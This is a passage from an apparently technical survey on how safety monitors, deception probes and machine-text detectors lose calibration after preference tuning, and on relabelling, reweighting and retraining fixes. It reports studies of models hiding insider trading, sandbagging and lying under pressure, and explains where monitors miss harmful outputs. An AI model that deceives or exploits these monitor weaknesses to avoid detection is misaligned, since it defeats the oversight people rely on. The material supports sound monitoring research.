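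Base models can be badly calibrated too. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reported calibration errors above 0.3 for every base model it tested on mathematics, mostly because of overconfidence. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then made the overconfidence worse. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately, but not when they reasoned first. On grade-school problems, the majority answer after reasoning was almost always right, even though many samples disagreed with it. A disagreement threshold set on direct answers would therefore raise too many false alarms when applied to reasoned answers. Instruct models that reasoned first were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones, so no single correction would work for both.

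Several causes probably contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. It also cites evidence that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses this effect in a correction that needs no retraining. Another cause is the reward models used in RLHF, which Leng and colleagues found to favour confident responses, according to *Calibrating the Evaluator* (2026). Correcting this bias during training reduced calibration error without reducing accuracy.

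Other remedies change the training in different ways. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the model's own token-level confidence as a reward. This improved calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions without harming accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trains the model, before reinforcement learning, to state in words confidence levels derived from its own sampled answers. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) adjusts the model and its calibration together, with one objective to reduce overconfidence and another to preserve the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

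*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a calibration reward that subtracts the absolute difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This would encourage overconfidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.42 for a confidence of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a confidence of 1. Squaring the difference fixes this. The average penalties become 0.21 and 0.30, and the penalty is lowest when confidence matches the chance of being right. Either version requires labels for which answers are right, and the paper acknowledges that these are usually unavailable for open-ended text.

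Operators who cannot retrain the model can rescale the monitor's scores instead. Liu used labelled answers to fit a logistic curve that converts token entropy into a probability of error, and the calibration error fell from 0.182 to 0.021. Such a curve makes the scores easier to interpret but does not change their ranking, so it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones when all have a semantic entropy of zero.

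## Correcting a monitor without new labels

Fitting a correction curve like Liu's requires labelled answers from the tuned model, which an operator may not have on release day. Without new labels, the operator can still reset the threshold, reweight the old examples, or adjust for a change in how common the monitored behaviour is. Each of these corrections assumes that tuning left something unchanged, and can mislead the operator if that assumption is wrong.

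### Resetting the threshold

The simplest correction is to score a sample of the tuned model's ordinary outputs and choose a threshold that flags an acceptable share of them. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) show that a threshold set on ordinary data can work well. They built a probe from simple examples of honest and deceptive behaviour and tested it on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. With the threshold set to flag 1% of chat data unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in more realistic tests, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999.

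These tests involve only a tuned model, so they don't show whether a new threshold can correct a base-model probe. The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to chats unrelated to deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that the probe sometimes responds to the topic of deception instead of the intent to deceive, so honest conversations about lying probably cause more false alarms.

*Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) gives a precise version of the rule for detectors of machine-written text. It comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn scores into decisions with a guaranteed error rate. Given n ordinary items and an acceptable false alarm rate α, the threshold is the score in position

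⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 items and α = 1%, that is the 990th score. If future ordinary items come from the same distribution as the sample, the false alarm rate is at most α on average. An unlucky sample can still give a higher rate. With 999 items, the true rate would be between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of samples.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of activation monitors for AI agents, applies a stricter standard by requiring 95% confidence that the chosen threshold meets the target. Even with the threshold at the highest score in the sample, this requires 29 independent harmless examples for a 10% target and 59 for a 5% target. By the same calculation, a 1% target needs 299. One of the study's test sets had only 23 independent templates for harmless tasks, too few for either the 10% or the 5% target.

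A large sample doesn't help if it is the wrong kind of text. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, the same study set a threshold for 10% false alarms, but the monitor flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases (18.7%). If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the sample used to set the threshold, the chance of a rate that high would have been 0.2%. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports a similar problem for a probe whose threshold let through 10% of positions in pretraining text, but 3.8% in answers full of numbers and 12.7% in instructions from a chat dataset. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that detectors of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) face the same risk, because curated harmless prompts differ from what real users write. The sample should therefore come from the tuned model's real traffic wherever possible.

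When a text detector uses a separate scoring model, the operator has reason to move the threshold if the human texts change, especially in their length, but not if the generator is tuned. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) found that the average log-likelihood score of human text rose from −5.48 at 10 tokens to −3.46 at 200, so one threshold cannot give the same false alarm rate at both lengths. The paper sets thresholds by length and lets the detector decline to judge. Its guarantee holds for a mixture of human sources as a whole, but not for each source separately or for new writers and subjects.

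Probes are easier to correct when only the model's weights have changed. The old labels still apply to the old texts, so the builder can run those texts through the tuned model and set a new threshold on the probe's scores. This would have reduced the extra false alarms that Tsatsos saw on distilled models, but it doesn't correct for changes in the texts themselves.

Another option is to correct the probe's inputs. For probes that rescale activations, as Tsatsos's do, recalculating the averages on the tuned model cancels any rise that is the same for every text. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tests this kind of repair and another that resets the threshold using the scores of unlabelled traffic. It cites a study of probes that predict a vision-language model's errors, in which post-training mostly shifted all the scores by the same amount.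 For its own probes, the correction also had to account for a change in the spread of the scores.

The related study also proves that no correction based only on unlabelled scores can give calibrated probabilities after every possible update. For instance, the average score could rise because the probe now scores the same texts higher or because harmful texts have become more common, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

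Resetting the threshold also cannot make harmful outputs score above ordinary ones again. If only the scores of harmful outputs fall, as in one of the first section's cases, an operator who checks ordinary outputs will find nothing to correct. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) points out that controlling false alarms does not limit misses.

### Harmful outputs in the "ordinary" sample

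Without labels, an operator cannot be sure that every output in the sample is harmless. Harmful outputs usually have high scores, so they push the threshold up. The monitor then raises fewer false alarms than intended but also misses more harmful outputs. The table shows the effect on the first section's monitor when the operator sets the threshold to flag 1% of a large sample. That monitor's scores average 0 for harmless outputs and 3 for harmful ones.

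| Harmful share of the sample | Threshold | False alarm rate | Harmful outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 2.35 | 0.93% | 74% |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.38% | 63% |
| 5% | 3.85 | 0.006% | 20% |

In the last row, 5% of outputs are harmful but the monitor flags only 1% of all outputs, so it can catch at most a fifth of the harmful ones. Contamination therefore matters little for rare behaviour such as help with weapons, but it could ruin a monitor for common behaviour such as sycophantic agreement.

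Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general version of this result. If the sample contains n₀ harmless and n₁ harmful outputs, then

false alarm rate ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) · (1 − α − F)

where F is the average share of the sample's harmful outputs that score no higher than the threshold. As long as F is below 1 − α, contamination makes the monitor more cautious about raising alarms. This holds for any monitor that ranks reasonably well, and the researchers saw it on all nine of their datasets. If tuning has made harmful outputs score lower than harmless ones, contamination can instead raise the false alarm rate.

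Deleting the highest scores from the sample also removes some that belong to harmless outputs, which lowers the threshold until false alarms exceed the target. Bashari and colleagues instead recommend labelling a small number of the highest-scoring outputs, such as 50, and removing only the harmful ones. This restored much of the lost detection in their experiments. It requires a few labels, but far fewer than building a new monitor.

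A threshold can also be set without any labels by guessing which scores belong to harmless items. *CyberCane* (2026), a study of phishing detectors, fitted two overlapping normal curves to the scores of unlabelled e-mail, treated the lower curve as legitimate mail and set the threshold from it. The target was 1% false alarms, but on one recent dataset the trained detectors used for comparison flagged 5% to 10% of legitimate mail. The paper's own detector met the target on that dataset and caught 62% of phishing, but it had no such advantage on older datasets. The method relies on the scores forming two groups, which is doubtful when harmful outputs are very rare.

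### Reweighting the old examples

Importance weighting keeps the labelled base-model examples but makes some of them count for more. In 2000, Shimodaira proposed weighting each training example by how much more probable it is in the new data than in the old. For a response y, the weight is the density ratio

w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y)

where π is the tuned model and π₀ is the base model. An average over the tuned model's responses then equals a weighted average over the base model's:

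Σ π(y) · f(y) = Σ π₀(y) · w(y) · f(y)

If f(y) is 1 when the monitor makes an error on y and 0 otherwise, both sides equal the monitor's error rate on the tuned model. A builder can also use the weights to choose the monitor's threshold or retrain it.

The three responses from the second section have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their weights at β = 0.5 are 0.07, 0.54 and 4.0. If each stands for a style of harmless answer, and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of answers in style A, 2% in B and 5% in C, the false alarm rate on the base model is 2.1%. The rate on the tuned model is the weighted average, 0.5 × 0.07 × 1% + 0.3 × 0.54 × 2% + 0.2 × 4.0 × 5%, or about 4.4%.

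Statisticians usually have to estimate the density ratio, but an operator with access to both models' probabilities can calculate it exactly, as Wu and colleagues do to detect machine-written text. The calculation requires the same prompts for both models and probabilities that reflect the sampling settings in use.

### Why the weights soon fail

Exact weights can still be useless if a few examples carry nearly all the weight. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

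(Σ w)² / Σ w²

which equals the number of examples when all weights are the same and falls towards 1 when a single example dominates. Dividing it by the number of examples gives the usable share of the data. For large samples, the usable share is 1 divided by the average of w² over the base model's responses.

The weights are easy to calculate for best-of-n sampling, a simple stand-in for preference tuning in which the model writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. A response that beats a share u of the model's other responses gets a weight of n · uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 16, the best responses have a weight of nearly 16, while the median response has a weight of 0.0005. The average of the squared weights is n²/(2n − 1), so the usable share is (2n − 1)/n². This agrees with a bound on a related measure of divergence in Mroueh (2024), *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy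 Alignment In Large Language Models*.

The usable share shrinks faster under the exponential formula for ideal preference tuning. If rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, tuning raises the average reward by s²/β and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL divergence is then s²/(2β²) and the average squared weight is exp(s²/β²), so the usable share is exp(−2 · KL).

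| Method | KL (nats) | Usable share | Effective size of 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 0.64 | 44% | 4,375 |
| Best of 16 | 1.84 | 12% | 1,211 |
| Best of 64 | 3.17 | 3% | 310 |
| Exponential reweighting | 2 | 1.8% | 183 |
| Exponential reweighting | 10 | two in a billion | less than 1 |

At a KL of 1.84 nats, exponential reweighting would leave 2.5% of the data usable, compared with 12% for best-of-16, because exponential weights have no upper limit, while best-of-n weights cannot exceed n.

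The best-of-n figures assume that each response is improbable, which is true of long answers. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that the standard KL formula behind the table, log n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper limit. If a model gives one of two equally likely answers, the KL never exceeds 0.69 nats however large n is, and the usable share never drops below half. Importance weighting may therefore work for a monitor that checks yes-or-no answers even when it fails for one that checks essays.

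The effective sample size can also be too pessimistic, because a few rare, enormous weights dominate the sum of squares. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, measure typical error instead and find that accurate estimates need roughly exp(KL) examples in fairly general conditions. At 10 nats, that is about 22,000 examples, whereas the usable share in the table implies that hundreds of millions are needed to get one effective example. Estimates only begin to become reliable at 22,000, and the error bound then shrinks slowly, in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the sample size (*Beyond exponential tilting*, 2026).

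An inequality in the same paper implies that the usable share is at most exp(−KL), whatever the shape of the rewards. In an earlier example, tuning made a 500-token answer about 1,000 times as likely. If that were typical of the tuned model's answers, the KL would be 6.9 nats and at most one example in a thousand would be usable. The change from a base model to a finished chat model would usually be larger, because it includes SFT.

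A monitor's builder can avoid extreme weights by basing them on a simple property of the response instead of its full text. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) notes that if one variable drives the whole change in the inputs, the ratio for that variable is enough. If tuning had only made answers longer, for example, the builder could just give long base-model answers more weight. Since tuning also changes vocabulary, format and content, weighting by length would correct only part of the text shift.

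Even ideal weights cannot correct a meaning shift, because weighting works only if a given text has the same chance of being a positive under both models. Suppose the monitor is meant to detect lies about what an agent has done. "I ran all the tests" may be true nearly every time the base model writes it but often false when the tuned model does. Giving the base model's sentence more weight then only increases the influence of a label that is often wrong for the tuned model. Weighting also leaves a representation shift in place, unless the builder runs the texts through the tuned model to get new activations.

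### A weighted threshold with a guarantee

Tibshirani and colleagues combine importance weights with conformal prediction. In the ordinary method, every score in the sample counts equally towards the threshold. In the weighted version, the score of example i has a share of

w(yᵢ) / (Σ w(yⱼ) + w(y))

where y is the new response and the sum runs over the whole sample. The new response's own share, w(y) divided by the same total, goes at an infinitely high score. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated shares reach 1 − α.

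To limit false alarms, a builder would use harmless base-model responses as the sample. The monitor then flags, on average, at most a share α of the tuned model's harmless responses, provided that harmlessness depends only on the text and the weights are exact up to a constant factor, which cancels.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five input variables. They built intervals meant to contain the true noise level 90% of the time. After they shifted the inputs, the ordinary intervals contained it only 82.2% of the time. Exact weights raised this to 90.8%, and weights estimated from unlabelled data raised it to 91.0%. Coverage varied more between trials than it had without the shift, and the smaller effective sample size fully explained the extra variation.

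Language-model outputs are much harder to handle. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that nobody can reliably estimate a density ratio for inputs as complex as prompts, and that very uneven ratios can make the method return every possible answer, which is valid but uninformative. Someone with access to both models' probabilities can compute the ratio for a model's responses directly, but the ratios may still be very uneven.

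The equivalent failure for a monitor is an infinite threshold. Suppose a builder has 1,500 harmless base-model responses with an average weight of 1, and the tuned model writes a response with a weight of 16. That response holds 16/1,516, or 1.06%, of the total weight. With α = 1%, a finite threshold requires the other responses to hold at least 99%, so the monitor cannot flag this response whatever its score. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the monitor misses any such response that is harmful. Preference tuning makes such responses more common because they have the highest rewards.

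The guarantee is also an average over all the samples the builder might have drawn. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies what can be guaranteed for the one sample the builder has. In one example, a small group of inputs has a weight of about 21 and the rest have weights near 1. Simple bounds based on the largest weight are as loose as if the sample were 21 times smaller. The paper derives sharper bounds and shows how to choose a stricter level that gives a guarantee for most individual samples.

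### Correcting for prevalence

Prevalence correction is for cases where tuning has made a behaviour more or less common but has not changed what harmful and harmless outputs look like. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate the new prevalence from a classifier's known error rates and its unlabelled outputs. For a monitor with two classes, the share of outputs it flags is

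flagged = TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p)

where p is the prevalence. Rearranging gives

p = (flagged − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

Suppose a monitor has a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 1%, and 5% of the base model's outputs are harmful. After tuning, the monitor flags 1.37% of outputs. The estimated share of harmful outputs is now (1.37 − 1)/(75 − 1), or 0.5%.

The operator can now correct the monitor's probabilities by multiplying the odds of harm by the new prior odds divided by the old ones. The prior odds were 5 to 95 and are now 0.5 to 99.5, so the multiplier is 0.095. An output that the monitor used to rate as 50% likely to be harmful now has a corrected probability of 8.7%. The correction doesn't change how outputs are ranked, but it shows reviewers how far to trust a flag and lets the operator choose a threshold that suits how much false alarms and missed harms now matter.

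Saerens and colleagues proposed another method in 2002, which *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes as a form of maximum likelihood estimation. The operator guesses the prevalence, adjusts the monitor's probability for each output to match, and averages the adjusted probabilities to get the next guess, repeating until the guess stops changing. This uses more information than counting flags, but it relies on the monitor's probabilities being correct. Guard models are often overconfident, so the operator would need to calibrate their probabilities first.

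Both methods fail if tuning changes the monitor's error rates. If prevalence in the example is still 0.5% but the new writing style has doubled the false alarm rate to 2%, the monitor flags 2.4% of outputs and the formula gives an estimate of 1.8%, almost four times the true prevalence. If false alarms fall instead, the estimate can even be negative. Tuning nearly always changes how a model writes, so an operator should treat the estimate as a rough check unless separate evidence shows that the error rates have not changed.

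Small errors matter more when the behaviour is rare. With 10,000 unlabelled outputs, the prevalence estimate of 0.5% has a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points from chance alone. If the builder measured the 1% false alarm rate on only 1,000 harmless examples, that adds an error of about 0.4 points, nearly as large as the prevalence. Lipton and colleagues also prove that the error can grow as the classifier gets worse at separating the classes.

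The weighted conformal method can also use prevalence, with each example weighted by the new frequency of its class divided by the old one (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). These weights are far less extreme than density ratios for whole texts, but they are valid only if the distribution of texts within each class stays the same.

### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a general limit on how badly a classifier can do on new data. Apart from a term that shrinks as the unlabelled samples grow, the bound is

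ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d + λ

Here h is the monitor and ε_T(h) is its error rate on the tuned model's outputs, which the operator wants to know. The operator can calculate ε_S(h), its error rate on the base model's outputs, from the old labelled data. The divergence d measures how different the two sets of outputs are for monitors of this type, on a scale from 0 to 2. The operator can estimate it without labels by training a classifier of a suitable form to tell base-model outputs from tuned ones. λ is the lowest combined error on the two sets that any single monitor of this type can achieve.

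For whole texts, the bound is usually too loose to help. If a classifier could separate base-model text from tuned text perfectly, d would be 2 and the bound would exceed 100%. The bound can be loose even for a threshold on one score. When both groups' scores rise by one unit in the first section's example, half the divergence can be as much as 38 percentage points. If 5% of outputs are harmful, though, the actual error rate rises by only about 7 points, from 2% to 9%.

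The bound is more useful for showing how a shift in meaning could go undetected. If the same text counts as harmless from one model and harmful from the other, no monitor that reads only the text can be right about both, so λ is large. Measuring λ requires labeled outputs from the tuned model. Without them, an operator could find that the two models' outputs look identical, with d near zero, and still have a monitor that fails.

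### Smoothing the scores of text detectors

Some corrections use labels from an old generator and none from the new one. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) applies this to detectors that score a passage token by token. It reports that neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores and that scores are unstable at the start of a passage. Its Markov-informed calibration pulls each token's score towards those of its neighbours and gives the opening tokens less influence. The calibration learns only four weights, which control how strongly "human" and "machine" neighbours affect each other.

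Suppose a detector gives a token a 40% chance of being machine-written and each of its neighbours an 80% chance. If all four weights are 0.5 and the token is well past the opening, one round of smoothing multiplies the token's odds by exp(1.2), or about 3.3, which raises its probability to 69%. Several rounds spread information along the passage, so one surprising word does less to hide that the rest of a paragraph is machine-written.

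Wu, Cheung and colleagues trained the weights on text from one generator and tested them on text from others. The AUROCs in the table are averages that also include results on new text from the training generator.

| Detector | Essays, before | Essays, after | DetectRL, before | DetectRL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Log-rank | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
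| Entropy | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Smoothing also caused some large losses that the averages don't show. On essays, it lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.59 for Claude's text and from 0.89 to 0.63 for text from a version of ChatGPT. The starting scores also look suspiciously low, since *Alignment Imprint* measured 0.86 to 0.92 for the same detector on DetectRL, although with different scoring models and a different selection of texts. Simple likelihood scores improved more consistently, with larger gains at strict thresholds. At a 1% false alarm rate on essays, smoothing raised the share of machine text that log-likelihood caught from 52% to 78%.

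These experiments change the generator, and in some tests the subject, but never compare a base model with its tuned version. The four weights reflect how scores cluster in the training generator's text. A detector with weights learnt from base-model output might therefore smooth the scores of tuned text too much or too little, and an operator would need labelled examples to find out.

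## Retraining on the tuned model's outputs and flagging unfamiliar ones

An operator who can collect the tuned model's outputs can retrain the monitor on them as well as reweight old examples. Even a few labelled outputs can improve a monitor, and unlabelled ones sometimes help too. A monitor can also flag text because it is unlike the monitor's training data. Researchers have tested these methods on changes of topic, generator or type of misbehaviour, but not on a base model and its tuned version, so their results apply to preference tuning only by analogy.

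### What a few labelled examples buy

Shen and colleagues tried to repair the classifier that had given 60% of human texts on unseen topics at least a 95% probability of being machine-written. They retrained it on ten human and ten machine-written texts from the new topic. Twenty texts are too few to retrain 355 million weights safely, so the researchers froze the original weights and added low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small extra matrices inside the network. They trained only the adapters and the final layer, about 0.7% of the model.

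They also prepared the adapters to learn quickly, using a form of meta-learning called first-order MAML. It repeats four steps 2,000 times:

1. Pick several familiar topics. From each, draw ten human and ten machine-written texts for practice, and 16 more of each kind for testing.
2. Copy the adapters' current starting values and take three training steps on the practice texts.
3. Calculate how the copy would have to change to do better on the test texts.
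4. Average these changes over the topics and apply them to the starting values, not to the copy.

When a new topic arrives, the operator takes the same three training steps on its 20 labelled texts. Shen and colleagues then blend the adapted detector's probability with the original's:

blend = w · p_original + (1 − w) · p_adapted, where w = 2 · |p_original − 0.5|

The weight w is 1 when the original detector is certain and 0 when it is undecided. The table shows the share of machine-written text each version caught at a 1% false alarm rate. The first four rows come from MAGE, where only the topic changed. In the last row, a detector trained on MAGE was tested on HC3, which has different topics and ChatGPT as its only generator.

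| Test | Original | Adapted | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten unseen topics, average | 58.8% | 62.5% | 69.0% |
| News (XSum) | 27.4% | 44.8% | 42.0% |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 55.2% | 73.8% | 83.2% |
| Simple explanations (ELI5) | 66.2% | 48.4% | 63.6% |
| HC3, average of five subjects | 89.6% | 86.0% | 92.1% |

A classifier trained on all ten MAGE topics caught 80%, so the blend recovered about half of the loss. Adaptation alone was less dependable and made detection worse on three of the ten topics and on HC3. Shen and colleagues report that the blend improved every MAGE topic. AUROC did rise on all ten, but the catch rate fell on ELI5. They also picked this weighting rule because it did best of several on these same tests, so its advantage may be smaller on new data.

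The rule is poorly suited to correcting overconfidence because it gives the original detector the most weight when that detector is most certain. If the original gives a human text a probability of 0.95, then w is 0.9 and the blend cannot fall below 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. Every human text in the overconfident 60% would therefore still be flagged at a threshold of 0.5. The blend does improve the order of the high scores. Suppose a human text and a machine-written one both get 0.95 from the original, but 0.1 and 0.9 from the adapted detector. Their blended scores are 0.865 and 0.945, and a threshold between the two separates them. The operator has to find that threshold, and for a 1% target the conformal rule needs at least 99 human texts on the new topic, more than the ten used for adaptation.

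The number of labelled texts mattered little. On HC3, the adapted detector caught between 86% and 88% whether it had 5 or 50 examples of each kind. Shen and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from the prepared starting values. A run with no labelled examples would show whether the labels contribute anything.

### Learning from unlabelled text

Unlabelled output from a new model is usually easy to collect. Developers can use it to train a detector whose internal features look the same for old and new text, in the hope that whatever still separates human from machine writing will work on both.

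*ConDA* (Bhattacharjee, Kumarage and colleagues, 2023) trained a RoBERTa classifier on labelled text from one generator and unlabelled text from another. Training jointly reduced the classification error on the labelled text, a contrastive loss, and the maximum mean discrepancy between the two generators' texts. The contrastive loss is low when a text's features are close to those of a copy with some words replaced by synonyms, and far from those of other texts. The maximum mean discrepancy measures the distance between the average features of the two generators' texts.

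The tests covered 30 pairings of six older generators on news articles. Compared with training on the labelled generator alone, F1 rose in 25 pairings, stayed the same in two and fell in three. The biggest rise was from 22% to 99%. Some detectors still needed a new threshold. One had an F1 of 44% but an AUROC of 0.98, which means it ranked the texts almost perfectly but its threshold was wrong.

A further test comes closer to measuring the effect of tuning. The researchers adapted six detectors, each using labelled text from one of the same six generators, to unlabelled news articles that included some by ChatGPT. None of the six generators was a chat model. AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.88, depending on the generator. Three of the six detectors did worse than OpenAI's 2019 detector, which scored 0.72 without adaptation. An operator with no labels for the new model would not know which generator's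 text to use.

*EAGLE* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024), a later method from the same group, needs no text from the new generator. It trains RoBERTa on labelled text from several older generators and adds a second classifier that tries to identify which one wrote each text. A "gradient reversal" layer flips the sign of the weight adjustments that would normally help this second classifier, so RoBERTa learns features that make the generators harder to tell apart. The paper reports scores within 4.7% of a fully supervised detector on unseen generators, including GPT-4 and Claude. Both methods were tested only on news, and the newer generators differed from the older ones in far more than tuning.

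Matching the distribution of a detector's features across old and new text can cause false alarms when the monitored class is rarer in the new text. Suppose half of the old texts are machine-written but only a tenth of the new ones are. If the distributions matched exactly, a detector that flagged half of the old texts would also flag half of the new ones, and at least 40 of every 100 new texts would be wrongly flagged. The risk is greater for harm monitors, because builders often train them on equal amounts of harmful and harmless text, while real misuse is rare.

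Pseudo-labelling, another approach, scores the new texts with the old monitor and uses its most confident predictions as labels for further training. If a confident prediction is wrong, training reinforces it. For example, a human text that scores 0.97 gets the label "machine", so training pushes its score towards 1 and raises the scores of similar human texts. Some of those then pass the confidence cut-off and join the next round with the same wrong label.

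Shen and colleagues did not try filtering by confidence, but their figures show that it would remove almost nothing on unseen topics. There, 99.4% of the original detector's scores were either below 0.05 or above 0.95, and only 69% of those confident classifications were correct. The test had equal numbers of human and machine-written texts, and 60% of the human ones scored above 0.95, so at least 37% of the texts labeled "machine" would be human.

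Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, reduce this risk by keeping real labels for one class. Their detector trains on texts known to be human-written and an unlabelled mixture of human and machine-written texts. It should recognise the known human texts while classifying as little of the mixture as possible as human. The method estimates what share of the mixture is human, sets aside that share by choosing the texts that look most human, and treats the rest as machine-written for the next round of training. It can use the resemblance among many texts from one generator, which a detector cannot find by judging each text alone.

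The researchers tested the method on scientific abstracts, mostly one sentence at a time. An ordinary classifier trained on text from Llama 3.3 caught 55% of text from gpt-oss-120b. Detectors adapted using unlabelled text from the new generator matched or nearly matched one trained on labelled examples of it. ConDA also worked well when adapted to the incoming text this way. The commercial detector Pangram also missed many AI-written abstracts at first. When GPT 5.4 came out in March 2026, Pangram identified 34% of its abstracts as wholly or partly AI-written in the researchers' test, and it did much better after an update in May. In Pangram's own test, the figure had been 99.5%, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

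The method suits detectors of machine-written text because tuning a model doesn't change human writing, but human writing does drift over the years. Ren and colleagues trained a classifier on abstracts from 2010. It recognised 86% of human sentences in abstracts from that year and 73% in those from 2020. When they used known machine text as the fixed class instead, recognition of human sentences stayed at about 90%, but the detector missed more machine text.

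A harm monitor has no such fixed class, because tuning changes the style of both harmless and harmful outputs. If a builder supplied harmless base-model outputs as the known class and the tuned model's outputs as the mixture, the monitor could meet the training goal perfectly by recognising the tuned style and flagging everything the tuned model writes. The builder would need harmless examples from the tuned model, and identifying them would require at least some labelling.

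### Training on a model's own lies

If a monitor fails because its training examples came from another author, retraining it on the monitored model's own outputs (on-policy data) should help. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, using about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of open models. They first asked a model a question neutrally, then asked again under pressure, such as a threat or a role to play. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 reviewed the case with all the relevant facts. This review changed about a quarter of the labels, which suggests that lies are hard to tell from confusion.

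The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models, again with low-rank adapters, to answer whether a transcript contained a lie. They trained on half the lie types and tested on both halves. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than prompting a model with no lie-detection training.

More data of the same kind did not close the gap. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and combining more types of lie did not improve results on new types. Transfer between types depended on surface similarity. Training on false denials of one ability helped detect deliberate underperformance at chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

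Hopkins and colleagues suggest several reasons. In one setting, a star next to a wrong answer led the model to choose it, and the model then gave a plausible reason that did not mention the star. The model may have no access to the real cause of its choice, and if so, training cannot teach it to report that cause. In role-play, the model may treat the fiction as true, so some of the labelled lies may not be lies. The detectors could also have learnt to recognise pressure, since in many of the published examples the truthful answer follows a neutral prompt and the lie follows a threatening or leading one.

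On-policy data therefore do not solve the problem of new kinds of misbehaviour, at least for detectors of this type. They may still be worth collecting for kinds the operator already knows about, where the gain was large. To measure how much of that gain depends on using the model's own writing, researchers would need a matching detector trained on another model's lies. A bigger model may also be a better choice than more training, since Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt.

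Tuning may make it harder to transfer a detector from one kind of falsehood to another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that post-training moves the representation of sycophancy away from those of other kinds of truth and falsehood. Probes trained on factual truth then fail to detect sycophancy, and probes trained on sycophancy fail on factual truth. The finding covers post-training as a whole, not preference tuning alone, but it means that a detector that transfers in a base model may not transfer in the tuned version.

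### Choosing what a probe may read

Hopkins and colleagues' detectors gave their verdicts as text, whereas a probe reads activations directly. A probe may transfer better if its builder limits which activations it can use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-play deception by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They then tested the probes on two harder tasks, in which the model hides insider trading in a report or deliberately underperforms (sandbagging).

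They first used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the training activations vary most, and kept the top 100 components. They then looked for a small group of these components on which a probe would transfer. One search repeatedly added the component that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the new task, although the probe's weights were still trained only on the role-play data. This search selected about 15 components for each of the two tasks.

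The other search used no data from the new task. For each component, a language model read the eight training texts with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the difference, and rated how well that difference would generalise. The researchers kept the 19 components that scored 6 out of 10, the highest rating given, in each of two runs. The table gives the AUROC of each probe.

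| Task | All activations | Components chosen by the language model | Components chosen with new labels | Probe trained on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

With the right components, training the probe on role-play data worked almost as well as training it on data from the new task. The activations therefore contained a transferable signal that the ordinary probe had not used. Keeping the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe worked no better than using all the activations, probably because those components reflected features of the role-play texts.

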